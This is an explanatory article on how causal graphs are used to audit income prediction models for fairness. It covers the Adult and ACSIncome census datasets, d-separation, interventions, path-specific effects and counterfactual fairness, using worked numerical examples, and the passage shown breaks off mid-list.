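# Causal graphs in fairness audits of income prediction models

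## Income prediction data and the parts of a causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. The arrows never form a loop, so the graph is also called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Researchers who audit income prediction models for fairness use causal graphs to describe how a difference between groups comes about. For example, a model may predict high income less often for women because it uses sex as an input, or because it uses weekly hours and women work fewer hours on average.

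An income prediction model uses facts about a person, such as age, education and occupation, to predict whether that person is likely to earn more than a set amount, which is $50,000 a year in most research. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that makes this prediction about its clients, under regulations that forbid it to disadvantage them by gender. An audit of such a model begins with a protected attribute, which is the attribute whose influence the auditor wants to examine, usually sex or race.

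### The Adult dataset

Much of the published work on this task uses the records that Becker and Kohavi released in *Adult* (1996). The UCI Machine Learning Repository's page for *Adult* lists 48,842 records from 1994 US census data, with 14 attributes for each person. Four describe the person's background (age, sex, race and native country). Education appears twice, once as a category and once as a number. Three attributes concern work (type of employer, occupation and hours per week), two concern the household (marital status and relationship to other members), and two give capital gains and capital losses. The remaining attribute is a weight that the Census Bureau calculates to make its sample representative, so it is not a trait of the person. The model has to predict a fifteenth column, which records whether the person's income is above $50,000.

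In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the records to the annual supplement of the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 US households. By then, more than 300 papers on fairness had used the dataset. Ding and colleagues matched its rows to the original survey and rebuilt a slightly larger version, with 49,531 rows, that gives each person's income in dollars.

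The rebuilt version exposed a problem with the $50,000 cutoff. In 1994 the median US income was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of the whole population, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. A model that predicts "below $50,000" for every woman is therefore right about nine times in ten. This explains why a standard logistic regression reaches 85 percent accuracy on Adult overall but 92.7 percent on women and 91.4 percent on Black people, even though models more often perform worse on historically disadvantaged groups.

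Ding and colleagues then varied the cutoff from $6,000 to about $70,000 and trained a new model at each step. They tracked demographic parity, which requires that the model predict high income for equal shares of each group. The size of the violation varied with the cutoff. Methods that enforce demographic parity also lost considerably more accuracy near $25,000 than near $50,000. Fairness results on Adult therefore depend partly on its unusually high cutoff.

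### Newer census data and current research

As a replacement, Ding and colleagues built a family of datasets from the American Community Survey. The survey goes to about 3.5 million US households a year, and recipients must answer it by law. The income task is ACSIncome, and the other four tasks concern employment, public health insurance, commuting time and change of address.

| | Adult | ACSIncome |
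|---|---|---|
| Survey | Current Population Survey, 1994 | American Community Survey, 2014–2018 |
| Records | 48,842 | 1,664,500 for 2018 alone |
| Attributes | 14 | 10 |
| In both | age, sex, race, education, marital status, relationship, type of employer, occupation, weekly hours | the same nine |
| Origin | native country | place of birth, including US state |
| In one only | capital gains and losses, education as a number, survey weight | none |
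| Cutoff | $50,000 | $50,000, which users can change |

Researchers can also split ACSIncome by state and year into 255 datasets, which lets auditors check whether a fairness adjustment holds in other states and years. Ding and colleagues found that a model adjusted to satisfy demographic parity in one state could violate it in another, while a model adjusted on 2014 data still satisfied it in 2018.

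Adult is still widely used in fairness research. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found it in 48 studies and listed it and a German credit dataset as the two most common choices. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) object to this reliance on a few flawed benchmarks and offer a collection of 44 datasets. They ran seven fairness methods on 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, and no method was consistently best. Many recent studies avoid relying on Adult alone by also using ACSIncome, as *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) does through that collection. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) also uses both, and sets the ACSIncome cutoff at the median, about $38,000, to avoid the unequally sized income groups that the $50,000 cutoff produces in Adult.

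Researchers tend to choose the newer data when they need many related tasks or want to study change across states or years. Kenfack and colleagues drew 120 test tasks from it (five prediction problems, three protected attributes, eight states) to examine tabular foundation models, which learn from many tables in advance and then make predictions on a new one without further training. *ShapShift* (2026) uses the same data to explain why a model's average prediction changes from one state or year to another.

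Research on causal fairness still relies on the Adult dataset. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) tests an audit method on it, and *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) uses a causal graph of Adult's attributes to explain a classifier's predictions. But no one knows the true graph behind the data. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) acknowledges this and takes its graph from earlier papers. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) chose Adult as a worked example partly because it has no measure of discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal access to schooling and jobs, all of which may affect income.

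Ding and colleagues present their data as a benchmark for algorithms, which they distinguish from social scientists' use of census data to study inequality. The same distinction applies to causal graphs, because a graph drawn to test a method on Adult may be good enough for that purpose and still be poor evidence about how American incomes arise.

### What an observed gap leaves open

The observed gap is the plain difference in average outcome between two groups, which some papers call total variation. For sex and high income it is

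P(income over $50,000 | man) − P(income over $50,000 | woman).

Demographic parity holds when the same difference, calculated on a model's predictions, is zero.

Consider two invented populations. In both, 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women earn over $50,000, a gap of 10 points.

- In the first population, pay depends on hours alone. Of the people who work short hours, 10 percent have a high income, and of those who work long hours, 50 percent do. Three quarters of men work long hours, and half of women.
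- In the second population, half of each sex works long hours. Women have the same chances as before, 10 percent on short hours and 50 percent on long hours, but men have 20 and 60 percent.

An auditor who sees only the 40 and the 30 cannot tell which population produced them, and more records of the same kind would not help. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) make the general point in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that statistical measures alone cannot separate such mechanisms, even with unlimited data.

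A breakdown by hours would distinguish these two populations. In real data, breaking results down by a relevant variable can sharply change a comparison between groups. In the 1973 admissions figures from the University of California, Berkeley, men's admission rate across the six largest departments was 14 percentage points above women's, yet four of the six admitted women at the higher rate. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

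An auditor should not necessarily break the figures down by every available variable. *Explaining, and Explaining Away, Inequality* (2022), a set of Carnegie Mellon University lecture notes on the income gap, explains why. Women in the United States are more likely than men to work part-time, have fewer years of job experience on average, and are more often in lower-paid occupations. Comparing a male and a female surgeon with equal hours and experience comes close to isolating unequal pay for the same work. But it leaves out why fewer women became surgeons, or why women do more of the child care and so work shorter hours, and sex discrimination may well contribute to those differences. The right comparison depends on what the auditor wants to learn and on how the variables affect one another. A causal graph is a way to write down those effects.

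### Nodes, arrows and paths

A simplified version of the graph in the Carnegie Mellon University notes has six variables and these arrows:

- sex → hours → income
- sex → education → occupation → income
- location → occupation

Each variable is a node and has one value per person. For example, weekly hours is 40 for one person and 20 for another.

An arrow represents a possible direct effect. The arrow from hours to income means that if a person's hours changed while the other variables stayed the same, income could change too. Plečko and Bareinboim stress that the effect is only possible, so a graph with the arrow is correct whether the effect is large, small or zero.

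The main assumptions in a causal graph are its missing arrows, since each one rules out a direct effect. This graph has no arrow from sex to income, so whoever draws it assumes that employers pay men and women the same when their hours and occupation are the same. Anyone who suspects otherwise has to add the arrow. Plečko and Bareinboim draw a dashed arrow with a head at each end when two variables share an unmeasured cause, and leaving it out assumes that there is no such cause.

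A mediator lies on a causal path from the protected attribute to the outcome, as hours does between sex and income. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlated even if neither affects the other. Age is a plausible confounder of marital status and income, since older adults are more likely to have married and have had longer to build a career. A collider is a common effect of two variables. Occupation is a collider in the graph above because education and location both have arrows into it.

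In this graph, education and location are unrelated, but both affect occupation, which makes occupation a collider. Among software developers alone, education and location become linked. A developer without a degree is more likely than one with a degree to live in a city full of software firms, because someone without a degree is more likely to have needed a good location to get the job. Looking only at people who share one value of a collider creates an association between its causes. The same can happen when a dataset includes only people who meet certain conditions, as Adult does by requiring some working hours and some income.

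These facts combine into a rule called d-separation for deciding when one variable carries information about another. A path is any route from one node to another along the arrows, whichever way they point. Holding a variable fixed means comparing only people with the same value of it.

- At a mediator, as in sex → hours → income, the path is open. Holding hours fixed blocks it: once an analyst knows how long someone works, that person's sex adds nothing more along this route.
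- At a common cause, as in marital status ← age → income, the path is also open, and holding age fixed blocks it.
- At a collider, as in education → occupation ← location, the path starts out blocked. Holding occupation fixed opens it, and so does holding fixed any later effect of occupation, such as income.

A path is blocked if any step along it is blocked. If the variables that an analyst holds fixed block every path between two other variables, those two must be statistically independent among people who share the fixed values. If a path is open, the two variables will be associated unless several paths cancel exactly, which is unlikely. The assumption that paths do not cancel exactly is called faithfulness.

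In the six-variable graph, hours and occupation together block both routes from sex to income. The rule therefore implies that, if the graph is right, men and women with the same hours and occupation should have high incomes equally often. A clear difference between them would count against the graph, while a match would be weaker evidence in its favor because other graphs can imply the same independences.

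If wages also differ between regions, the graph needs an arrow from location to income. Holding occupation fixed then opens a new path: sex → education → occupation ← location → income. Men and women with the same job and hours may now differ in income even if no employer treats them differently, and an auditor who relied on the first graph would mistake the difference for unequal pay. Holding location fixed as well blocks the new path, so the correct comparison is between men and women with the same job, hours and location.

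### Structural causal models and interventions

A causal graph contains no quantities. A structural causal model supplies them, by adding to the graph an equation for each variable. The equation gives the variable's value from its direct causes and from unmeasured factors, and the model also specifies how those unmeasured factors vary across people. The two invented populations above both fit one such model, which has the same form as an example that Plečko and Bareinboim work through. Let S be 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, H be 1 for long hours, and Y be 1 for an income over $50,000:

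- H = 1 if U_H < 0.5 + λS, and otherwise 0
- Y = 1 if U_Y < 0.1 + αS + βH, and otherwise 0

U_H and U_Y represent everything unmeasured that affects hours and income. For each person they are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The coefficient λ is the effect of sex on hours, β the effect of hours on income, and α the direct effect of sex on income. A man has a high income with probability 0.1 + α + β(0.5 + λ), and a woman with probability 0.1 + 0.5β. Subtracting the second from the first gives

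observed gap = α + λβ.

The first population has α = 0, λ = 0.25 and β = 0.4. The second has α = 0.1, λ = 0 and β = 0.4. Both have a gap of 0.1. An auditor with data only on sex and income can calculate this gap but can't determine α, λ and β from it, because infinitely many combinations give the same result in the formula.

Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving every other equation unchanged. In the graph, this deletes all arrows into that variable. An intervention that puts everyone on long hours is written do(H = 1). In the first population, half of the men and half of the women would then earn over $50,000, so the gap would disappear. In the second, 60 percent of men and 50 percent of women would earn over $50,000, so equalizing hours would leave the gap at 10 points.

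Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. Suppose half of a population is young and half is older, and that marriage makes no difference to income within either age group. Of the young, 20 percent are married and 10 percent have a high income. Of the older people, 80 percent are married and 40 percent have a high income. Across the population, 34 percent of married people then have a high income, against 16 percent of unmarried people, and this 18-point difference comes entirely from age. If an intervention made everyone married, 25 percent would have a high income, the same as if it made everyone unmarried.

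The analyst can get from the first pair of figures to the second without an experiment, by calculating the share with a high income inside each age group and averaging the results according to the size of the groups:

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z), summed over all values z.

Here X is marital status and Z is age. The formula is valid when Z includes no effects of X and blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. The analyst can check these conditions only with a graph. An effect is identifiable when it can be calculated from the data, assuming the graph is correct.

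We can at least imagine setting someone's marital status. Fairness audits often need to set sex or race, written do(S = 0) in the model above, but some critics deny that setting these has a clear meaning.

### Recorded income and predicted income

An audit involves two incomes per person. Recorded income is the earnings listed for the person in the survey, and predicted income is the model's output. They need separate nodes in the causal graph because they have different causes.

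Recorded income has many causes, including employers, schools, families, laws and much else that no census column captures. Every arrow into this node is an assumption about society that informed people can dispute. Predicted income has only the causes that the developer gave it. If the model takes age, education, occupation and hours as inputs, only those four nodes have arrows into predicted income. An auditor with access to the model can read these arrows off its list of inputs. The auditor can also intervene on an input by changing that entry in a person's record and running the model again, but cannot rerun the labor market that produced the recorded incomes.

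Many papers nonetheless use a single node for recorded and predicted income. *CausalPre* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2025) justifies this by assuming a reasonable classifier, defined as one whose output probabilities are close to those of the recorded labels for any given inputs, and therefore uses the two variables interchangeably. This may do little harm for an accurate model with no fairness adjustment.

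Using one node for both recorded and predicted income fails when developers deliberately make predictions depart from the records. On the national ACSIncome data, Ding and colleagues trained a model that predicted high income for White people 17.7 percentage points more often than for Black people. They then adjusted its thresholds separately for each group. The gap in predictions fell to 0.3 points and accuracy fell from 81.7 to 79.2 percent, while recorded incomes did not change. Thresholds that differ by race also add a direct arrow from race to predicted income. The adjusted model comes very close to demographic parity but uses race directly, and only a graph with a separate node for predicted income can represent both facts.

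Removing the protected attribute from the inputs deletes the direct arrow but leaves the indirect routes in place. A model that isn't given sex as an input can still respond to it through occupation, hours or marital status. To address this, Kenfack and colleagues withhold the protected attribute at prediction time and also train their model to discard information that would reveal it. Their fairness measures improved by 32 to 75 percent relative to the strongest comparable model, while accuracy fell by 2 to 11 percent.

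The auditor also needs knowledge beyond the model to establish the indirect paths. In sex → occupation → predicted income, the auditor can verify the second arrow by experiment. The first arrow is a claim about how men and women come to hold different jobs, and it is the same claim whether the path ends in predicted or recorded income. The auditor can test the effect of changing only the entry for sex with the model alone, but needs an account of how sex affects occupation in society to say how the entry for occupation should change with it.

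## The view that an audit should separate fair from unfair paths

An auditor may object to a bank that scores women lower because they are women, yet accept one that scores part-time workers lower, even though more women than men work part-time. Several researchers have built audits on this distinction. An expert draws a causal graph and labels each path from sex or race to income as fair or unfair. The auditor then measures how much of the gap between groups comes from the unfair paths.

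Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect of the protected attribute along unfair paths. One of their examples is a construction firm hiring workers. An applicant's sex should not affect the decision directly. Nor should sex affect the decision through the applicant's number of children, because bearing children should not harm women's careers. But the firm may reasonably test physical strength, even if women score lower on average. An accounting firm would have trouble defending the same test, so Nabi and Shpitser call the choice of unfair paths a "domain specific issue."

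### Fair and unfair labels

Labeling every path takes work because each added mediator can double the number of paths. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) call this "tedious in practice" and label variables instead. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute affects in a way the auditor accepts, such as choice of department in the Berkeley admissions figures. A proxy variable, such as a person's name, is also affected by the protected attribute, but the auditor thinks it should not influence the prediction.

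In the terms of Kilbertus and colleagues, a skeptic objects to every path from the protected attribute to the prediction unless it passes through a resolving variable, while a benevolent auditor accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy. If nobody has labeled marital status as a resolving variable or a proxy, the skeptic objects to the path sex → marital status → predicted income and the benevolent auditor accepts it.

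As with sex, leaving a proxy out of the model's inputs does not remove its influence if the proxy affects another input. The solution that Kilbertus and colleagues propose is to keep the proxy as an input and choose its weight so that its direct influence cancels the one through the other input. In their linear example the model's score is

R = λ_P · P + λ_X · X,

where P is the proxy, X is another input, and raising P by one unit raises X by β. An intervention that raises P by one unit then changes the score by λ_P + λ_X · β, which is zero when λ_P = −λ_X · β. If marriage added two hours to the working week and the model gave three points per hour, it would have to subtract six points from married people.

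Labeling each variable as fair or unfair is sometimes too coarse. An auditor might object if employers give women fewer hours than men in the same job, but accept shorter hours that come with an occupation. The hours variable then lies on both an unfair path, sex → hours → predicted income, and a fair one, sex → occupation → hours → predicted income. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) describes a graph with this pattern, and an auditor can handle such a graph only by labeling its paths.

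Data cannot replace the graph in either case. Kilbertus and colleagues proved that, even after the auditor has chosen the resolving variables, no criterion calculated from the protected attribute, the inputs and the recorded outcome can determine in general whether the most accurate predictor has an unresolved path. Their proof uses two graphs that can generate identical data, only one of which has such a path. The data are identical only if some paths cancel exactly, which violates faithfulness. Kilbertus and colleagues argue that such cancellation is plausible because developers produce it when they tune a model to remove a proxy's influence.

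### How an expert draws the graph

An expert who draws a graph for data like Adult can work in four steps.

1. **List the variables, including those that nobody measured.** Zanna and Sano (2025), in *Uncovering Bias Paths with LLM-guided Causal Discovery*, built an artificial version of Adult with a known graph and wrote down the direct causes of each of its 15 variables. In a second version they added an unmeasured variable for privilege and access to institutions, which affects years of education, capital gains and weekly hours.
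2. **Order them in time.** A later event cannot affect an earlier one. Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt (2024), in *Combining Fairness and Causal Graphs to Advance Both*, recommend at least three tiers: protected attributes, which the other variables cannot affect; the outcome, which affects nothing else; and everything else in between.
3. **Justify each arrow.** For sex → hours, the reason might be that women do more of the child care. Since an arrow stands only for a possible effect, an expert who is unsure should keep it.
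4. **Justify each omission.** For every pair without an arrow, the expert needs a reason to believe that neither variable directly affects the other. The expert should also ask whether some unmeasured factor affects both, and draw a dashed two-headed arrow if one might.

Adult makes the second step difficult because it gives people's current marital status and job without dates. Some people marry before they finish their education and others after. A higher income may also make marriage more likely, but a graph without loops cannot include arrows in both directions between marital status and income. The expert would have to split each variable by date, which Adult's data does not allow. Cohausz and colleagues also caution that experts usually do not know all the relationships and that their beliefs may not match the data.

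### Where published graphs place marital status

Three papers that take this approach to the Adult dataset examine marital status: Nabi and Shpitser's paper; Zhang, Wu and Wu's *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (2016); and Chiappa and Gillam's *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018). Chiappa (2019) published a later version of the 2018 paper under the same title. The table also includes Zanna and Sano's artificial data.

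| Graph | How it was made | Causes of marital status | Direct effects of marital status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nabi and Shpitser | By hand | Sex, age, nationality, and a hidden cause that also affects income | Education, work, income |
| Chiappa and Gillam | Same graph without hidden causes | Sex, age, nationality | Education, work, income |
| Zhang and colleagues | By an algorithm, with variables in three time tiers | In the second tier, with education; sex affects it | On paths to income |
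| Zanna and Sano | By hand | Age, sex | Relationship, income |

In all four graphs, marital status lies on a path from sex to income. Nabi and Shpitser include an arrow from marital status to education, while Zanna and Sano include no arrow between the two.

The arrow to education changes what counts as unfair. Nabi and Shpitser treat occupation, hours and type of employer as one group, called "work" here, which leaves eight causal paths from sex to income. They label five of them unfair:

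- sex → income
- sex → marital status → income
- sex → marital status → education → income
- sex → marital status → work → income
- sex → marital status → education → work → income

The three fair paths run through education, work or both, but not through marital status. An auditor who thinks that people usually finish their education before they marry would delete the arrow from marital status to education, which would remove two of the unfair paths.

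### Formulas for the effects

Let S be 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, M be marital status, and Y be 1 for a high income. Y(1) is the income class a person would have if an intervention set S to 1. Y(1, M(0)) is the income class the person would have with S set to 1 but with the marital status they would have had with S set to 0. Writing E for the average over the population, Nabi and Shpitser give these definitions:

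- total effect = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]
- natural direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0)]
- natural indirect effect = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(1, M(0))]

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. "Natural" means that each person keeps the marital status they would have had with S set to 0, whereas a controlled effect gives everyone the same marital status.

A path-specific effect extends the idea to any chosen set of paths:

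path-specific effect = E[Y with S = 1 along the chosen paths and S = 0 along all others] − E[Y(0)].

For the five unfair paths above, S is 1 in the equations for income and marital status and 0 in the equations for education and work. Education and work still change if marital status does.

These definitions refer to combinations that nobody observes, such as a man with the marital status he would have had as a woman. If there are no hidden common causes, the auditor can still calculate the average from ordinary data:

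E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ P(Y = 1 | S = 1, M = m) · P(M = m | S = 0), summed over all values m.

If there are measured confounders such as age, the auditor also adjusts for them.

The effect along unfair paths may not be identifiable, even with a correct graph. This can happen when a hidden cause affects both the mediator and the outcome, or when a fair path and an unfair path pass through the same variable and then split. Suppose education comes before marriage, and an auditor labels sex → education → marital status → income unfair but sex → education → income fair. To calculate the unfair effect, the auditor would need each person's education to respond to a change of sex on the first path and stay the same on the second, but no data show both values of education for the same person.

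Researchers disagree about what to do when the unfair effect is not identifiable. Zhang and colleagues delete arrows from the graph until they can calculate the effect. Nabi and Shpitser call this "redefining success," because a graph that no longer matches the auditor's beliefs cannot ensure fairness in the real world. They would rather measure the hidden cause, calculate bounds on the effect, or use a larger set of paths whose effect is identifiable. The larger set is useful only if its effect is at least as big as the unfair one, which it may not be if some of its paths favor women and others favor men. *PC-Fairness* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) offers a single definition that covers most earlier path-based criteria and describes identifiability as a critical barrier to using any of them in practice.

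### A worked example

The following figures describe an invented population.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Married | 60% | 30% |
| High income among the married | 45% | 40% |
| High income among the unmarried | 15% | 10% |
| High income overall | 33% | 19% |

The observed gap is 14 points. What it means depends on why more men than women are married.

Suppose first that marital status is a mediator, so the graph has the arrows sex → marital status → income and sex → income, with no confounders. The total effect of sex is then the full 14-point gap. If men had the same marriage rate as women, 0.3 × 45 + 0.7 × 15 = 24 percent of them would have a high income. The direct effect is the 5-point difference between this figure and the women's 19 percent. The indirect effect is the remaining 9 points, from 24 to 33.

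Now suppose that sex does not affect marital status, and the two are associated only because they share a cause. Changing someone's sex would then not change their marital status, so the auditor should compare men and women with the same marital status. The difference is 5 points among the married and 5 among the unmarried. The total effect is therefore 5 points, and the other 9 are not an effect of sex. A shared cause of sex and marital status is hard to name, but a dataset can show the same pattern if inclusion depends on both, for example if a survey of workers leaves out many married women who have no paid job.

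The same records therefore support a total effect of 14 points or 5, depending on the graph.

The split between direct and indirect effects is simple here because being a man adds 5 points whether or not the person is married. If 55 percent of married men had a high income instead of 45 percent, the gap would be 20 points. The direct effect would then be 8 points if the auditor used women's marriage rate and 11 points if the auditor used men's. An audit report should therefore state which group's marriage rate it used as the baseline.

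### Results on the Adult dataset

All three papers on Adult label the direct path and the paths through marital status unfair. They differ in how they measure and remove the effect along those paths.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Nabi and Shpitser | Chiappa and Gillam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair effect before correction | 2.5 points direct, 17.5 through marital status | Odds ratio of 3.16 for all unfair paths together | Not estimated |
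| Unfair effect after correction | 1.3 points direct, 4.9 through marital status | Odds ratio held between 0.95 and 1.05 | Not estimated |
| Accuracy before | Not reported | 82% | 82.7–82.9% |
| Accuracy after | About 80.5% | 72% | 79.4–80.2% |

Zhang and colleagues reduced every variable to two values so that their algorithm could finish. They counted an effect above 5 points as discrimination, and by that threshold they found none on the direct path and a large amount through marital status. Their repair changed the probability of a high income, given its direct causes, just enough to bring both effects under 5 points. They then generated new training data from the result. Their figures warrant some caution because they report 65,123 records, while Adult has 48,842. The extra 16,281 records match the size of Adult's standard test set exactly, so they probably included it twice.

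The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. In Nabi and Shpitser's unconstrained model, a woman's odds of a high income would be 3.16 times as high if her sex were changed to male along the unfair paths only. A woman with a 10 percent chance of a high income would then have about a 26 percent chance. They then refitted the model with the ratio between the two odds held close to 1. Dropping sex from the inputs left accuracy at 82 percent, but they reject that approach because sex still affects the prediction through marital status.

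The correction reduced accuracy because the constrained model averages over marital status, education and work instead of using each person's own values, and predicts from sex, age and nationality alone. The resulting accuracy of 72 percent is poor. Since $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of income, a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be right about 76 percent of the time.

Chiappa and Gillam try to keep more of the individual information. They estimate the unmeasured factors behind a person's marital status, change sex to the baseline value along the unfair paths, and calculate what the person's marital status and its consequences would then have been. Suppose that all the married women in the invented population would still be married if they were men. Three in seven of the unmarried women would also be married, to reach the men's rate of 60 percent. With men as the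 baseline, the corrected chance of a high income is 45 percent for a married woman and about 28 percent for an unmarried one. Averaging over marital status would instead give every woman 33 percent.

This works only if the estimated factors do not carry information about sex. To prevent that, Chiappa and Gillam added a penalty after 5,000 training steps. Just before the penalty began, corrected accuracy was 81.7 percent, but the estimates for marital status still differed sharply between men and women, so the correction was incomplete. Accuracy was 80.2 percent after 8,000 steps and 79.4 percent after 15,000. By 20,000 steps it had fallen to 74 percent, below the 76 percent that a constant prediction would achieve. Even at 8,000 and 15,000 steps, the corrected model had lost roughly 40 to 50 percent of the uncorrected model's advantage over a constant prediction.

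A loss of accuracy is not necessarily a fault, because the test compares predictions with recorded incomes, which on this view already reflect unfair effects. The size of the loss still helps an auditor compare remedies. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) proposes dividing the reduction in the gap from constraining each causal path by the resulting loss in predictive performance.

Researchers also disagree about whether these effects can be calculated from Adult at all. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) argues that the experiments by Chiappa and by Nabi and Shpitser do not meet the conditions that would guarantee identifiability. If that is right, an estimate such as 3.16 may not equal the unfair effect even in a very large sample.

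### Do the labels decide the result?

The main objection to this approach is that the auditor makes the moral judgment when labeling each path fair or unfair, and the calculation only quantifies it. The invented population supports this objection. With marital status as a mediator, two auditors who agree on the data, the graph and the arithmetic can report different unfair gaps. The gap is 14 points if the auditor objects to both paths and 5 if the auditor objects only to the direct path.

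Supporters of the approach accept this. In *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), Kilbertus makes "deliberate judgment calls" about variables central to the method, and Cohausz and colleagues leave the final decision about each influence to the expert. The supporters' best reply is that people who use simpler methods make the same judgment without stating it. As Chiappa and Gillam point out, anyone who strips all information about the protected attribute from the data assumes that its whole influence is unfair. An auditor who only checks that sex is not an input assumes that every indirect path is fair. With a labeled graph, a critic can see which path is in dispute, change its label and recalculate.

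This is a good answer to the charge that the method hides a moral judgment. But it does not show that anyone has defended the judgment, and the work on Adult suggests that researchers often copy it from earlier work. Nabi and Shpitser explain why a firm should ignore the number of children, but in their analysis of Adult they simply state that they want to remove the effect through marital status. *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components* (2023) adopts the same unfair paths, citing both their work and Chiappa's. *Capuchin*, by Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), treats education, occupation and hours as fair and marital status as unfair, "as is common in the literature." Their method needs only these labels, not a full graph, and one version removed almost half of the measured bias with a 1 percent loss of accuracy.

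The fair label on occupation deserves at least as much scrutiny. If discrimination helps explain why fewer women become surgeons, as the Carnegie Mellon University notes suggest it may, an audit that accepts every path through occupation as fair leaves that discrimination out of its total. To address this, an auditor can report the result under several sets of labels. In *Causal Graphs and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025), Cohausz, Kappenberger and Stuckenschmidt make a related proposal to include stakeholders.

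Auditors can also choose to label different parts of the graph. *Procedural Fairness Through Decoupling Objectionable Data Generating Components* considers an auditor who objects to the arrows sex → income and marital status → income. Its remedy for the Adult dataset sets marital status to "married" and leaves each person's sex unchanged, so the auditor doesn't have to imagine a woman as a man. The paper also reports that Chiappa's correction, which does change sex, lowered the share of people whom the model approved. An audit that checks only whether the unfair effect is gone would miss this drop.

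Auditors who agree on which paths are fair could still disagree about the facts of where the arrows go. Two auditors who both object to any effect of sex through marital status will report either 14 points or 5 in the invented population, depending on whether they think sex affects marital status. Most methods of this kind rely on detailed knowledge of the graph, which *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* describes as a demanding assumption. With its own method, the user must still specify which variables are acceptable, but a coarser graph is estimated from the data.

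## The view that each person's prediction should survive a change of sex or race

An audit that separates fair from unfair paths usually reports averages, and an average effect of zero can hide unequal treatment. Suppose a model would score half of all women higher if they were men and the other half lower by the same amount. The average effect of sex would be zero, even though sex would affect every woman's prediction. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) use this kind of case to argue that fairness needs a standard for individuals.

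Their criterion, counterfactual fairness, requires that a person's prediction would have been the same had their protected attribute been different, with the consequences of that difference followed through. Write Ŷ(s) for the prediction that a person would receive if an intervention set the protected attribute S to s. For a person whose actual attribute is s and whose other recorded attributes are x, the criterion is

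P(Ŷ(s) = y | X = x, S = s) = P(Ŷ(s′) = y | X = x, S = s)

for every output y and every other value s′. Both sides refer to people with the same actual record, so the formula compares a woman with herself as a man, and not with the men in the dataset.

### The three steps

The calculation has three steps, which Kusner and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* illustrates them with a tax authority that predicts fraud from a person's income, a scenario based on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Income runs from 0 to 1 and follows the equation

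income = 0.5 + 0.2 × local + noise,

where "local" is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9.

1. **Infer the person's unmeasured factors.** Bob's noise is 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2.
2. **Change the attribute.** Set "local" to 0 and keep the noise at 0.2.
3. **Recompute everything that the attribute affects.** As an immigrant, Bob would have had an income of 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7.

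The auditor then runs the model on the new record, an immigrant with an income of 0.7. The model passes in Bob's case if it predicts the same 20 percent probability of fraud that it gave Bob. For a whole dataset, the paper reports the share of negative predictions that become positive after the change, and the share of positive ones that become negative. It repeats the audit over many graphs because Bob's 0.7 depends on the assumed arrow and equation.

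In an audit of an income model, income is the output, and the auditor recomputes inputs such as hours and occupation.

### Changing only the entry for sex

An auditor could skip the equations, change the entry for sex in each record and run the model again. That is a different test, and the two can give opposite verdicts. Suppose that weekly hours follow the invented equation

hours = 36 + 6 × man + noise.

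A woman who works 40 hours has a noise of 4 and would have worked 46 hours as a man. Here are her scores from two models:

| Model | Actual score | Only the entry for sex changed | All three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × hours | 80 | 80 | 92 |
| 2 × hours − 12 × man | 80 | 68 | 80 |

The first model ignores sex, so changing a person's recorded sex does not change the prediction, but the model is not counterfactually fair. The second model uses sex as an input and is counterfactually fair, because the 12 points it subtracts from men cancel the effect of their longer hours.

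Kusner and colleagues make the same point with a car insurance example, in which aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of a certain race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive. An insurer that predicts accidents from color alone overcharges people of that race, and adding race to the inputs corrects the error. If the equations are linear, an ordinary regression on color and race is counterfactually fair. This result depends on race having no effect on accidents, and if the protected attribute does affect the outcome, as sex may affect income, the ordinary regression is not counterfactually fair.

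Changing a single entry in a person's record can also produce a combination that hardly anyone has. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, call this the naive approach and give the example of changing a person's race but keeping their zip code in a segregated city. They instead pair each person with a real member of the other group who has the same recorded outcome and the most similar financial attributes. This method needs no causal graph, but they do not claim that the matches are valid causal counterfactuals. They tested it on Adult and other datasets. On Adult, both people in a pair are in the same income class, so the comparison cannot show how sex affected who reached that class.

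### Building a model that passes

Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to build a counterfactually fair model, each with stronger assumptions than the one before.

- **Use only variables that the protected attribute does not affect.** Such a model passes whatever the equations are, but it may have little to work with. In Nabi and Shpitser's graph of Adult, only age and nationality remain.
- **Estimate an unmeasured variable.** The developer assumes, for example, that a student's knowledge affects their grades and test scores but does not depend on race or sex, and then predicts from the estimated knowledge.
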